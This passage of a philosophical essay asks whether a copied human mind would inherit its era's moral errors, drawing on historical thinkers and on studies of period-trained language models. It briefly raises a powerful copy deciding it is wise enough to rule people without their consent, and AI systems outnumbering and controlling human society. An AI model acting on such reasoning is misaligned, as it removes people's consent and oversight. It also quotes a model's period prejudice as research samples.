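In 1762 Jean-Jacques Rousseau published two influential books within weeks of each other. In *The Social Contract* he argued that nobody can have a right to enslave anybody, because the words "slavery" and "right" contradict each other. In *Emile*, a treatise on education, he gave his ideal pupil freedom and independence of judgment, but planned the education of the boy's future wife entirely around men. He wrote that she should learn to please them, look after them and make their lives agreeable, and get used early to bearing a husband's injustice without complaint.

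Rousseau argued that nature had made men strong and active and women weak and passive, so each sex was perfect in its own way and comparing them was pointless. He also thought that an unfaithful wife did far more harm than an unfaithful husband, because she could leave a man raising another man's children, and that women therefore had to be restrained and to care about their reputations. Someone might accept much of this as fact and still not see why it should oblige a woman to put up with injustice. Rousseau recognized a similar gap between fact and obligation when he wrote about slavery, and denied that superior strength could ever create a right.

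Immanuel Kant is harder to explain away, because his moral theory rests on the dignity of every rational being and forbids treating a person merely as a means. In 1764 he wrote that a woman whose head was full of Greek might as well have a beard. In his 1784 essay on enlightenment he seemed to see a problem, since he blamed self-appointed guardians for persuading "the entire fair sex" that thinking for oneself was dangerous. But in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), his last major work on ethics and law, he placed all women among the "passive" citizens, who could not vote, along with apprentices and household servants. He reasoned that a voter must be his own master and not depend on someone else for his living. An apprentice could hope to become a master, and Kant insisted that the law must leave that path open. His readers still argue about whether he meant to leave it open for women.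 In the same book he justified a husband's authority by appeal to the man's natural superiority in managing the household's common interests.

Theodor von Hippel, the mayor of Kant's own city and a regular guest at his table, published a book in 1792 arguing for women's civil equality. Kant, like Berkeley, therefore had a critic close at hand. But he had no pressing reason to think the critic was right, since nearly every institution he knew was based on the opposite assumption.

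### Descartes, Malebranche and Kant on animals

René Descartes argued in the *Discourse on the Method* (1637) that animals are a kind of machine. If someone built a device with the organs and outward shape of a monkey, he wrote, we could not tell it from a real one. We could recognize an imitation human being, because it could not answer whatever people said to it or use reason in every situation. He concluded that only people have a rational soul. In a letter of 1649 he added that this view was kind to human beings, since it cleared them of any suspicion of crime when they killed and ate animals.

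Scholars dispute whether Descartes thought that animals feel nothing. In the same letter he said that he did not deny them sensation, so far as it depends on a bodily organ, and elsewhere he wrote of their fear, hope and joy. The philosopher John Cottingham drew on such passages in *A Brute to the Brutes?* (1978) to argue that Descartes never held the monstrous doctrine for which he is famous. The reply is that, on Descartes's own theory, being aware of a pain requires a mind. If animals have no mind, their "sensation" can only be movement in the nerves, and a yelping dog would not be aware of any pain.

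Nicolas Malebranche, a Catholic priest and one of Descartes's most important followers, wrote in *The Search after Truth* (1674–75) that animals "eat without pleasure, cry without pain". One of his arguments in the book was that suffering is a punishment for sin, animals have never sinned, and a just God would not let the innocent suffer, so animals cannot suffer. This argument rested on his confidence in God's goodness, even though the evidence from the animals themselves pointed the other way. According to a story that reached print at second or third hand, he once kicked a pregnant dog and told a shocked visitor that it felt nothing, but the story may well be false.

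Kant knew that animals suffer, but he told his students that we have no direct duties to them because they are not self-conscious and exist only as means to human ends. He thought our duties concerning animals are really duties to humanity. In his view, a man who shoots his dog when it is too old to work does not wrong the dog, but he damages the kindness he ought to show people. In 1797 Kant condemned painful experiments done merely out of curiosity and said that an old horse or dog deserved gratitude for its service, but he considered this gratitude a duty to oneself.

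These three views would need different corrections. Better biology should have changed Malebranche's mind, if anything could, and it might have changed Descartes's. It would not have changed Kant's, because he already accepted the facts and limited direct moral concern to rational beings. Almost nobody now defends Malebranche's view, but some philosophers still defend versions of Kant's, and most people still eat meat, so not everyone would agree that Kant made a grave error.

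### Bentham, Mill and partial success

Some people at the time recognised wrongs that others missed. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, asked what could justify leaving animals without legal protection. He argued that protection should depend on whether a creature can suffer, rather than on whether it can reason or speak, and pointed out that a grown horse or dog is more rational than a newborn baby. He compared the treatment of animals to slavery, and hoped people would one day see the number of a creature's legs as no better an excuse for tormenting it than the colour of a person's skin is for tormenting them. In the same footnote he accepted killing animals for food, on the grounds that they do not dread the future and that a butcher gives them a quicker death than nature would.

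John Stuart Mill, the most influential English moral philosopher of the next century, opposed slavery and defended Bentham's position on animals. In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), he argued that the legal subordination of women was wrong in itself and should be replaced by "perfect equality". As a member of parliament in 1867, he had already tried to give women the vote, but lost by 196 votes to 73. His best argument was that nobody could know what women were naturally capable of, because nobody had ever seen them except in a state of subjection to men.

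Mill also spent 35 years working for the East India Company, which ruled much of India. In *On Liberty* (1859), which defends individual freedom against society, he wrote that "despotism is a legitimate mode of government in dealing with barbarians", provided the ruler aimed to improve them and the means worked. Until a people was ready to learn from free discussion, he thought, it could do no better than obey a good despot, if it was lucky enough to find one. He attributed the differences between peoples to history rather than race, a better view than many of his contemporaries held. But although he thought subjection hid what women could do, he did not ask whether it might do the same to Indians.

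Mill's mistake is a bad one for a powerful copy to inherit. Most of the errors above concern particular victims, but his is a general principle that lets people who think themselves wiser rule others without their consent. A copy that ran faster and knew more than everyone around it could easily decide that it was wise enough to rule them.

A committee that examined Mill on slavery, women and animals would have rated him highly but learned little about how he would govern India. Rousseau would have passed a test on slavery but failed one on women. Such questions can still be useful as a test. Mill and Bentham each got several difficult questions right when most people got them wrong, so moral insight may well carry over from one subject to another to some degree, though it plainly did not carry over completely.

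### Benjamin Lay and the choice of a template

Seven years after Berkeley's baptisms and Edwards's purchase, a man told a meeting of Quakers in Burlington, New Jersey, many of whom owned slaves, that slaveholding was the greatest sin in the world. He then ran a sword through a hollowed-out book, spattering the slaveholders with red juice from a bladder he had hidden inside. The historian Marcus Rediker describes the scene in Smithsonian magazine's *The “Quaker Comet” Was the Greatest Abolitionist You’ve Never Heard Of*.

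Benjamin Lay had been a shepherd, a sailor and a shopkeeper in Barbados, where he saw an enslaved man kill himself to escape another whipping. He wrote a long book against slaveholders, *All Slave-Keepers That Keep the Innocent in Bondage, Apostates*, and had his friend Benjamin Franklin print it because he knew the Quaker overseers would never approve it. He refused goods produced by slaves and made his own clothes. He drank milk but ate no meat, since he thought it wrong to kill animals for food, according to an 1856 Quaker periodical quoted in the University of Geneva's *Lay, Benjamin (1682-1759)*. He had very little formal education, but on slavery, and arguably on animals, he was well ahead of everyone discussed so far.

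Benjamin Lay's local Quaker meeting, in Abington, expelled him in January 1738. Boston 1775's *Spreading the Story of Benjamin Lay* (2022) gives the date as the thirtieth day of the eleventh month of 1737, because the Quaker year then began in March. That autumn the Quaker overseers in Philadelphia condemned his book and declared that he did not belong to their religious community. Quakers reclaimed him 279 years later, according to UK Disability History Month's *Radical Abolitionist Benjamin Lay Reclaimed by Quakers 279 Years Later*.

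If the Quakers of 1738 had been asked to choose one person whose mind should be preserved, they would surely have passed over Lay, even though few communities have taken conscience more seriously. They might have chosen Robert Jordan, a travelling minister who had gone to prison in Virginia rather than pay tithes to the established church. His willingness to suffer for his principles was strong evidence of moral seriousness, but he also owned slaves and led the effort to have Lay removed.

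Not all of the Quakers' reasons for disowning Lay were bad. Stephen Angell, in a review of Rediker's biography *The Fearless Benjamin Lay*, notes that English Quakers had already disowned Lay in the 1720s for disrupting worship, before slavery became his main subject. The official reason in Pennsylvania was that his certificate of transfer from England was improper, a technical matter, though Angell accepts that his attacks on slaveholders may have had a lot to do with it. Lay called slaveholders the offspring of Satan and blamed Jordan for his wife's death. Even someone who admires him enormously might not want an immortal and all-powerful copy of him. The committee would have been right to worry about his temper, but that worry would have led it to reject the candidate who was loudest and clearest about slavery.

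Lay's wife Sarah was another candidate. She was a popular preacher who shared his views on slavery but not his tactics, according to Swarthmore College's *Fearless and Fiery*, and she remained a member in good standing until she died in 1735. The Quakers could have chosen her without embarrassment, but they would have chosen her for her good conduct and learned her opinion of slavery afterwards, if at all. Her case suggests that a committee could accidentally pick someone who is right. It could not do so reliably, because it would be using the standards of its time to judge which departures from those standards were wise and which were cranky.

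### How far hand-picked cases can go

People who write about past moral error choose striking examples, so a list like this one doesn't show how common blind spots were among the morally serious. For every minister like Edwards, there may have been several who quietly disapproved of slavery and left no record of it. There is also a bias in the other direction, because historians have looked for early opponents of slavery since that side eventually won, and have made some of them much more famous than they were in life. Nobody has a random sample of good people from 1740, and it is not obvious how to draw one.

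The surviving texts also come mostly from people with power. We know Edwards's opponents only through his arguments against them. There are few records of Sarah Lay. The receipt for Venus records her name, her price and the date, but nobody wrote down what she thought of the sale. There is no good reason to exclude enslaved people from the serious moral thinkers of the period, and if they are included, many of those thinkers had no blind spot about slavery, or at least about their own enslavement. The premise can still hold, since it requires only that many serious people were blind, not all of them. But the meaning of "the moral views of the era" changes, because a template would carry the views of a particular group within the era, and the people most likely to be offered a brain scan are not usually those with the least power.

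The closest thing to a systematic count is Jean Soderlund's *Quakers and Slavery* (1985), which traced slave ownership among the leaders of the Philadelphia Yearly Meeting, the body that set the rules for Quakers across the region. About 70 per cent of its leaders between 1681 and 1705 owned slaves, compared with about 10 per cent by 1756. Owning slaves is not the same as sincerely approving of slavery, and wealth probably explains part of the earlier figure, because Quakers tended to choose well-off leaders. Most Quakers in Pennsylvania owned no slaves, as Angell points out. In the early years, a committee would therefore have been more likely to pick a slaveholder if it chose one of the leaders than if it chose a member at random.

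## Whether people today are likely to hold comparable errors

The Quaker leaders of 1700 were badly wrong about slavery, but that does not show that anyone alive now is wrong about something as serious. A mind copied today would come from a person who grew up with human rights, votes for women and laws against cruelty to animals. If people have already corrected their worst mistakes, the copy would inherit no comparable error.

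Evan Williams thinks people today probably hold moral errors comparable to those of the past. He gives two arguments, neither of which requires him to identify a specific error. One generalises from the record of other societies, and the other counts the ways a society could go wrong.

### The record of other societies

Williams challenges his readers to name one society, other than their own, that did not oppress people for their race, sex, religion or parentage, fight needless wars or exploit foreigners, and routinely torture prisoners. He doubts there is one. Many of these societies thought well of themselves. The Romans crucified people and kept slaves, but they considered themselves civilised because, unlike the barbarians, they had given up human sacrifice. That was real progress, but they had no way of knowing how much more remained, and Williams argues that we don't either.

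He is also suspicious of the idea that today's values are the right ones, because his generation would then be the first to find them obvious. His parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted. Some generation may eventually get everything right, but he expects its parents to have got nearly everything right, and his generation's parents did not.

*Are we in the midst of an ongoing moral catastrophe?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2019) finds the historical premise solid but identifies a weak point in the assumption that the present resembles the past, since we may now have reached a complete understanding of morality. It answers that hardly anyone feels that they have. People are regularly unsure whether they should give more to charity, eat meat or put their families ahead of strangers.

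The historical record of past moral errors is somewhat weaker evidence than its length suggests. Societies took laws, religions and slaves from their neighbours, so a hundred slaveholding societies did not make a hundred independent mistakes. The record makes it reasonable to expect that we hold some grave moral error, but we can't use it to calculate how likely that is.

### Fifteen chances to be wrong

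In his other argument, Williams asks the reader to imagine that all their favourite political causes have won and society runs exactly as they think best. He believes a catastrophe would probably still be under way, meaning something as bad as seriously victimising about a million people a year. We might be wrong about who has moral standing or what harms them. We might also misjudge how to weigh one person's interests against another's, how to punish, which distant misery we may ignore, or what we owe to people not yet born.

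If you are 95 per cent confident, on each of 15 independent matters, that present practice is not catastrophic, the chance that you are right about all of them is 0.95^15, or about 46 per cent. It is therefore more likely than not that at least one of these practices is catastrophically wrong.

Changing the assumptions changes the result a great deal:

| Assumption | Chance of no catastrophe |
|---|---|
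| 15 independent matters, 95% confidence on each | 46% |
| 15 independent matters, 98% confidence on each | 74% |
| 30 independent matters, 95% confidence on each | 21% |
| 15 matters, 95% confidence on each, all right or all wrong together | 95% |
| 15 matters, 95% confidence on each, no more than one can be wrong | 25% |

This estimate assumes that the possible errors are independent. Without that assumption, a 95 per cent chance of being right on each of the 15 matters is compatible with anything from a 25 to a 95 per cent chance of no catastrophe, depending on how the errors are related. Some probably occur together. Someone who wrongly thinks that only human beings count will be wrong about farms, fishing boats and laboratories. Others exclude each other, as Williams notes, because we cannot be punishing the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently. He considers his figures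 very conservative, since a full list would have far more than 15 entries and he would give some of them much more than a 5 per cent chance of error.

The 95 per cent in the table makes correlation look more reassuring than it is. The expected number of errors is 15 times 0.05, or 0.75, however the errors are related. If they all occur together or not at all, there is a 5 per cent chance of making all fifteen.

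The result also depends on the confidence figure. With 15 independent matters, the chance of no catastrophe passes one half when confidence on each reaches about 95.5 per cent, so a tiny change in Williams's number reverses his "more likely than not". Nobody can tell by introspection whether they are 95 or 98 per cent sure about prisons, and the person supplying the number is the one whose judgment is in doubt. Berkeley would presumably have put his confidence in the lawfulness of slavery well above 95 per cent. A better way to set the figure is to look at how often confident people have turned out to be wrong, but that requires the historical record, so the two arguments are less separate than they appear. A reader unmoved by history could claim 99.9 per cent confidence on every matter and calculate a 98.5 per cent chance of no catastrophe.

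### From a society to one person

Williams's conclusion is about a whole society, and by his definition many of its members must share responsibility for a moral catastrophe. A copy is one mind, so the conclusion does not automatically apply to it.

A moral catastrophe can also be defined without requiring shared responsibility. *No Easy Eutopia* (Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, 2025) uses the term for any sufficiently large loss of value, whoever is responsible for it.

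Under that usage, a disaster caused by a single ruler would count. The other two parts of Williams's definition, seriousness and scale, apply to a copy only if the copy has enough power.

The argument from history is weaker when applied to one person, because a society can do terrible things while some of its members object, as Benjamin Lay did, and others take part despite knowing better. Suppose that one person in ten recognizes each of two errors. If the two were independent, one person in a hundred would be free of both. Recognizing one error probably makes a person somewhat more likely to recognize the other, so the true share would be higher, but most people whose minds were copied would still have at least one of the errors.

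Even reformers tend to keep most of the views of their culture. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, the philosopher Michael Huemer argues that it is much easier to depart from one's culture slightly than greatly. His example is John Locke, who saw that persecuting people of other religions was wrong but would not extend toleration to atheists, because he thought their promises and oaths could not bind them.

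The argument from many possible errors applies more easily to a copy. Williams was already testing one person's judgment by considering a society that runs exactly as that person thinks best, which is close to what a copy in charge would produce. An individual can also have errors that the rest of society lacks. Other members of a parliament would outvote someone with a monstrous theory of punishment, but nobody could outvote a copy ruling alone. Careful selection might make the person copied better than average, but each remaining error would be more dangerous without other people's votes. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

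The damage from one moral error depends on how the things that matter combine. The same essay, part of Forethought's *Better Futures* series, gives a toy model in which the value of a future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each scored from 0 to 1. Six scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is only about 0.02. If value works like that, a copied mind that got five large questions right and one badly wrong would lose nearly all the possible value, whereas it would keep most of it if the factors added up instead.

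### Has progress used up the large errors?

The best support for an optimistic reply also comes from Huemer, who argues that values have moved in one direction for centuries, towards treating people as moral equals, respecting the individual and opposing gratuitous violence. In Europe, the murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. No country in 1800 was a democracy by modern standards, and about half are now. Every country has outlawed slavery. He thinks the best explanation is that these liberal values are correct and people gradually discover this. In each period, some people are a little less biased than their contemporaries and argue for a modest reform, which later reformers build on. If he is right, someone copied in 2026 should be much closer to the truth than someone copied in 1730, and might have only small errors left.

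Huemer writes that moral development "is not at its end", and in *The Conscience of a Human Being* he calls our treatment of animals the largest failure of conscience. People slaughter about 74 billion animals a year for food. He thinks it a plausible guess that a decade of factory farming causes more suffering than human beings have experienced in all of history. In *Moral Progress*, Ruiz de Lira (2024) writes that most moral progress still lies ahead, in how we treat animals, foreigners and future generations.

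The liberal trend also leaves some of the hardest questions open. The principle that all persons are equal does not settle who counts as a person, or how much one person must give up to help another. A society could follow this principle completely and still be wrong about the moral status of fetuses, pigs or software.

Slate Star Codex's *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015) disputes that the trend is evidence of moral truth. It points out that people in a dozen civilisations have also converged on wearing neckties, which doesn't make ties the objectively correct fashion. Huemer's case is stronger than this comparison suggests, because the changes he describes affect many separate issues and fit together. But the trend is not perfectly steady. The pollster Gallup reports that growing American acceptance of many behaviours once thought immoral has levelled off or reversed in recent years. This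 is weak evidence against a trend lasting several centuries, because it covers only a few years in one country and some of those behaviours have little to do with equality or violence.

### Judging the past by present standards

Another objection is that the past was bound to look bad because we judge it by our own standards. Even if moral opinion had drifted at random, each generation would tend to judge its distant ancestors more harshly than its grandparents, because the distant ancestors' views would usually differ more from its own. A long list of ancestral errors might therefore show only that our ancestors' views were different from ours.

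But if moral views only wander at random, we have no reason to trust our own either. Forethought's essay notes that many past worldviews would condemn the present for its decadence, lack of respect for elders, and loss of honour and warrior virtues. These worldviews conflict with ours and often with one another, so most of them must be mistaken somewhere, and random change would give us no grounds for thinking ours is the exception. Some past errors can also be identified without relying on our moral standards. For example, Aristotle's belief that some people could not reason for themselves was false whatever one thinks of slavery.

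Philosophical Disquisitions observes that a conservative might deny that the past was so bad. But if our ancestors were right about sex, religion or authority, then many people today are wrong about these subjects, and a copy of one of those people would be wrong too.

Williams assumes that there are moral truths, and he accepts that someone who denies this can reject every item on his list. Someone who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that no moral truths exist, and otherwise accepts his figures, gets a 57 per cent chance of no catastrophe (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.46). People who define a moral error as a view they would reject after full reflection can use the same arithmetic by asking how confident they are that they would still hold each of the 15 views after that reflection.

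### Candidates that point in opposite directions

Some of the possible errors are familiar political disputes, and on most of them it is possible to be badly wrong in either direction.

If human fetuses have the same right to life as adults, the United States has tolerated about a million killings a year for decades. If they do not, Williams points to the million or so American women a year who become pregnant by accident and raise the child, often with serious setbacks to their education and careers. Many presumably do so because their culture taught them, perhaps falsely, that it was right.

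Farmed animals are so numerous that even a small moral weight for each one matters. Williams supposes that a pig is a hundredth as conscious as a person and that the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness. Americans slaughter a hundred million pigs a year, which would then be as bad as killing a million people. *The Conscience of an Omnivore*, a reply to Huemer, denies that eating meat is wrong. It argues that people are entitled to put human good above animal good, and that public outrage at animal torture shows that meat eaters are not indifferent to cruelty. If that is right, abolishing meat would put half a million American meat workers out of work without correcting any wrong.

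Williams roughly calculates that at least 1.5 million American prisoners would be free if the United States imprisoned people at the rate of Britain, Canada or Mexico. But a society can also punish too lightly to give victims what they are owed. More than a billion people are desperately poor or horribly oppressed, and richer people could do much more for them. On Huemer's libertarian view, though, a government that taxed its citizens heavily to help them would be doing something we would call theft if a private person did it.

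Future people cannot complain about how we treat them. By neglecting the risk of extinction, we might prevent billions of happy lives on other worlds. Forethought's essay adds that some environmentalists, and some people who care most about preventing suffering, would instead consider settling those worlds a catastrophe.

AI systems might one day have minds that matter morally. If so, owning them like other software could be a grave wrong on an enormous scale. According to Forethought's essay, the opposite mistake would be to give them full rights, including the vote. They could then multiply until they outnumbered human voters and controlled most of society. If human values are distinctively important, almost everything worthwhile might be lost as a result.

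A copy with power over these matters would have to take a side, since leaving things as they are is also a choice. Choosing a cautious person to copy would not protect its makers from error, because someone who is cautious about killing fetuses may for that reason risk demanding too much of women.

### Signs that a practice will look bad later

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, in *What Will Future Generations Condemn Us For?*, a newspaper article of 2010, suggested three signs that later generations will condemn a practice:

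1. People have already heard the arguments against it.
2. Its defenders tend to appeal to tradition, human nature or necessity instead of offering moral arguments.
3. Its supporters avoid learning things that would make them face what they are part of.

Slavery showed all three: the case against it had been around for centuries, its defenders asked how anyone could grow cotton without slaves, and people who ate the sugar did not think about where it came from. Appiah also named four present-day candidates: prisons, industrial meat production, the institutional care of the elderly and damage to the environment (Green, *What will future generations condemn us for?*, 2010). On meat, he observed that Bentham made the argument about animal suffering in the eighteenth century, and that people who eat factory-farmed bacon rarely defend it morally and try not to think about it (quoted in Hot Air,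 *What will future generations condemn us for?*, 2010).

The signs are less neutral than they look. Patheos' *Today's moral blind spots* applies them from a Christian standpoint and concludes that they fit abortion best, though Appiah left it off his list. A defender of abortion rights would reply that the second sign is missing, because her side offers a moral argument about a woman's authority over her own body. Some meat eaters offer moral arguments too. Drinking alcohol would arguably have shown the signs in 1900, when the case against it was old and many drinkers appealed to custom and preferred not to think about the harm. Yet Appiah himself cites Prohibition as a movement that now seems misguided.

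Opinion polls confirm that many of the candidate errors are quite visible to the public. Quillette's *Why It's Time to End Factory Farming* (2018), an opinion article, reported that around 47 per cent of American adults supported a ban on slaughterhouses. The figure is surprising for a country where most people eat meat, and some respondents may not have thought through what a ban would mean for their own diet. Still, it is hard to call a practice wholly unseen when nearly half the public will tell a pollster that it should stop.

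In May 2026, a record low of 45 per cent of Americans told Gallup that medical testing on animals was morally acceptable (The Washington Times, 2026), down from 65 per cent in 2001 (Baptist Standard, *Gallup poll reveals Americans’ views on moral issues*). Moral acceptance of the death penalty fell from 71 per cent in 2006 to 52 per cent, a drop that the Death Penalty Information Center's *New Poll Shows More Americans View the Death Penalty as Morally Unacceptable* (2026) calls drastic.

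Gallup found that 49 per cent of respondents considered abortion morally acceptable and 41 per cent considered it wrong. On questions that divide people this evenly, 95 per cent confidence looks high, because people on the other side are often just as confident.

On contested questions, the copy's views could depend on who is chosen as the template. According to the Miami Herald (2026), 76 per cent of Republicans and 33 per cent of Democrats accept the death penalty, and the gap over wearing fur is smaller. A committee could ask candidates about both issues, but like the Quakers of 1738, it would judge the answers by its own standards.

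Neither polls nor Appiah's signs can reveal an error that nobody has yet pointed out. Williams tries to imagine one. The nerves joining the two halves of the brain might let a dominant mind in one half give orders to a subordinate mind in the other, rather than uniting the halves into one mind as we assume. There would then be some 300 million slaves in America, bored and frustrated inside other people's heads. The example is far-fetched, and he means it to be something his readers have never considered. Green comes closer to describing how it might feel to notice a real error. After adding several items to Appiah's list, he writes that there is probably something wrong with how we treat mental illness, "but I can't quite pin it down".

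## What a copy inherits from its era: evidence from language models

If people alive today share some grave moral error, a faithful copy of one of them would very probably have it too, for the same reason it would have the original's good qualities. A scan precise enough to preserve George Berkeley's charity would also have preserved his views on slavery.

The main doubt is whether a moral blind spot would survive in a copy cut off from the society that helped sustain it. No one has copied a human brain, so the closest evidence comes from *period language models*, which are trained only on texts written before a chosen date.

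### Models that stop at 1913 and 1930

A language model learns by predicting the next word or part of a word (a *token*) in a huge body of text and adjusting its internal numbers (its *parameters*) to predict better. It picks up facts, turns of phrase and opinions from the text. Telling a modern model to play a Victorian does not remove what it has learned about later times. Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, an essay by a historian who tested a period model before its release, describes a modern model playing Abraham Lincoln as still "a 2026 chatbot" underneath.

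In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe Talkie-1930, one of the largest period models. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases published up to the end of 1930. To keep later knowledge out, they used software that discards documents containing anachronistic strings of words. They also avoided the newest text-recognition systems, which tend to insert modern facts when transcribing old pages. To teach the model to hold a conversation, they started with etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias.

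Some later knowledge still got into Talkie, including some information about the Second World War and the division of Germany. Its makers also used Claude, a modern model, to grade how well it followed instructions, and Levine and colleagues accept that this made its behaviour less true to the period. After this grading, a smaller, earlier version answered in the style of an internet list.

TypewriterLM has an earlier cutoff and stricter rules for its training data. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026) trained the 7.24-billion-parameter model on 54 billion tokens published between 1700 and 1913, nearly all from books in Harvard's library. They removed library stamps, web addresses and editorial notes. For the conversation training, they accepted an answer only if its words came from an old source passage, apart from a short list of common words such as "the" and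 "this". The model still showed some knowledge of the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. The researchers traced both leaks to long-running publications catalogued under the year they began.

Such leaks are rare. When Luo and colleagues asked Talkie and TypewriterLM about historical events, each model showed knowledge of fewer than 1% of those after its cutoff. But attitudes are harder to check than facts, and they warn that later social values may have leaked in unnoticed. If so, a period model would probably seem less prejudiced than its period was.

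### Talkie's verdicts on moral questions

In *Time Machine Experiments* (September 2026), Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues randomly assigned 240 adults in the United States and Britain to talk with either Talkie or GPT-5.5, a modern OpenAI model. After a short conversation, each participant saw four unfinished sentences on moral topics and predicted whether the model would call the thing described good, bad or neither, and why. The sentences came from a set of twelve, on married women's paid work, contraception, the death penalty, spanking, euthanasia, abortion, interracial marriage, premarital sex, same-sex relations, women in high political office, police permits for guns, and openly gay teachers.

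The two models gave opposite answers on ten of the twelve. Talkie's answers described interracial marriage as "unsuccessful" because "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage", and described both the death penalty for murder and spanking a child who misbehaves as "justifiable". The sentence about married women came from a 1936 poll question on whether a wife should earn money in business or industry if her husband could support her. Yakura and colleagues print only those three of Talkie's answers, so its answer about working wives is unknown.

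Ten out of twelve doesn't measure how far moral opinion in general has moved, because the researchers chose contested questions, some of them from surveys that showed large changes in American opinion. GPT-5.5's answers also took no side in 94 of 300 early trials, so the researchers forced it to choose one. Talkie's verdicts on euthanasia and on spanking changed between repeated runs.

It is also uncertain how well Talkie represents the opinions of 1930, because there are no polls from that year to compare it with. The researchers compared eight of its verdicts with the earliest polls they could find, which date from 1936 to 1969. It matched public opinion on five, only slightly better than the four expected from coin tosses, though opinion may have changed between 1930 and the polls.

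The participants' own questions to Talkie may be more informative. Many participants challenged it for supporting equality in general while judging particular groups unequally. Jefferson described the same gap in the Virginian planters' belief in liberty. Talkie seems to have picked up both the principle and the exceptions to it.

The experiment's main result was that talking to Talkie lowered participants' opinion of people who lived 100 years ago. On a seven-point scale, participants rated how much those people valued being kind, honest, nice and good. Their average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 after they talked to Talkie, compared with a fall from 5.54 to 5.39 after they talked to GPT-5.5. Part of the difference may come from being told that Talkie was historical. One participant wondered "what we believe now that future generations will find shocking", but on average Talkie was not clearly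 better than GPT-5.5 at making people reconsider their own values.

### Polish newspapers and American bestsellers

Language models trained on old Polish texts show how easily an inherited prejudice can go unnoticed. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, trained models of several sizes on about 3.1 billion words of Polish published from 1800 to 1918, much of it from newspapers and magazines. Given the prompt "The Jewish question in Galicia", a medium-sized model produced a stereotype of the time, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The largest model wrote what looked like a population study but used invented numbers, with 700,000 foreign Jews in one line and 82,000 Jews in the whole province three lines away.

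That prompt invites prejudice, so Kocur also collected 2,577 continuations of prompts that named no group. About 12 per cent of them (320) mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group anyway. Kocur read 32 of those and judged three to be prejudiced. At that rate, about one in a hundred of the 2,577 continuations would be prejudiced, though three cases are too few for a reliable estimate. Someone who chatted with this model about ordinary news could easily miss its antisemitism, and a committee interviewing a copy could miss a prejudice in the same way.

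To compare one decade with another, Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, collected 593 bestselling novels from 1950 to 2019, a collection they call BookPAGE. They took three modern models and trained a separate version of each on the novels of each decade. Then they had every version complete sentences such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is" fifty times, and counted who appeared. These are some of the results for one of the models, Llama 3, as percentages of completions:

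| Who appeared | 1950s | 1960s | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A woman as chief executive | 8 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 12 | 12 | 22 |
| A same-sex partner as a woman's fiancée | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 10 | 12 |
| A Black mathematician | 28 | 26 | 28 | 22 | 28 | 14 | 6 |
| A Muslim defacing a monument | 22 | 34 | 18 | 36 | 26 | 38 | 48 |

The first two rows look like progress, but the last two do not. The researchers suggest that the attacks of 11 September 2001 explain the rise in the last row after the 1990s. If novels are any guide, a template from 2015 would be better than one from 1955 in some ways and worse in others.

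These percentages are a rough guide at best. A rise from 4 to 12 per cent means six completions instead of two. The models had also learned from modern text before they were trained on the novels. The 1950s novels never mention a CEO, so the 1950s answers about chief executives must draw partly on that earlier training. The same may be true of the Black mathematicians, who were surely uncommon in the popular fiction of the time. Still, the three models showed similar patterns after training on the same books, which suggests that the novels had some effect. Madhusudan and colleagues were measuring associations, however, and someone can picture most chief executives as men without thinking that they ought to be.

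### From an era's writing to one person's mind

A period model blends the work of many authors. When Res Obscura asked Talkie "what year is it?" 100 times, the median answer was about 1860. One answer named James Buchanan as the current American president and Abraham Lincoln as his expected successor. Asked about itself 70 times, Talkie usually described a man, often a Londoner, with an occupation such as physician, journalist or gentleman.

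A copy would come from one person, shaped by a particular time, family and group of friends, whereas a language model trained on a period's texts learns from many authors. The person copied might be someone like Benjamin Lay, an eighteenth-century abolitionist whose book against slaveholders would make almost no difference to a model trained on billions of words. Period models are therefore better evidence about what typical published authors would pass on to their copies than about what a carefully chosen person would.

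Language models offer some evidence on whether a moral error can survive without the society around it. Talkie has no property to protect or neighbours to please, yet it still produced a period objection to interracial marriage, so text alone was enough to carry the error. The laws and expectations of the time had already shaped that text through the people who wrote it, but they would also have shaped a template's brain by the day of the scan. A copy would therefore be likely to start out with the error, though this evidence does not show how long the error would last once those pressures were gone.

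Studying period models cannot answer that second question, because their parameters stay fixed while people use them. Talkie may change its answer during a conversation, but the conversation has no lasting effect on the model. It has never lived among people its opinions would harm, or had to defend those opinions to them. A person can reconsider after such experiences, and the case for copying a mind depends heavily on that ability.

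It is still unclear whether an argument can change Talkie's verdict, even within one conversation. Participants challenged its reasoning, but Yakura and colleagues do not report whether it changed its verdict in response. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) describes such a test for modern models, in which one AI agent tries to change another's answer to a moral problem. It can offer facts or argue that a different answer fits values the other agent already holds. The second method resembles Moody-Adams's account of moral progress, in which people apply a principle they already accept to someone they had left out. An experimenter could try this method on Talkie by appealing to its general support for equality.

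But a change of verdict would be hard to interpret. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) describes adding persuasive material to moral dilemmas, such as claims about what other people think. A model that then changes its verdict may be responding sensibly to new evidence, or it may just be susceptible to framing. Retelling a dilemma from a different point of view also shifted verdicts, although the moral conflict was the same. The experimenter would have to give Talkie bad arguments as well as good ones to see whether it responds to their quality. If a case for restoring slavery changed its verdict as easily as a case for interracial marriage, the change on marriage would be very weak evidence that Talkie responds to good arguments.

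### Human feedback and written principles

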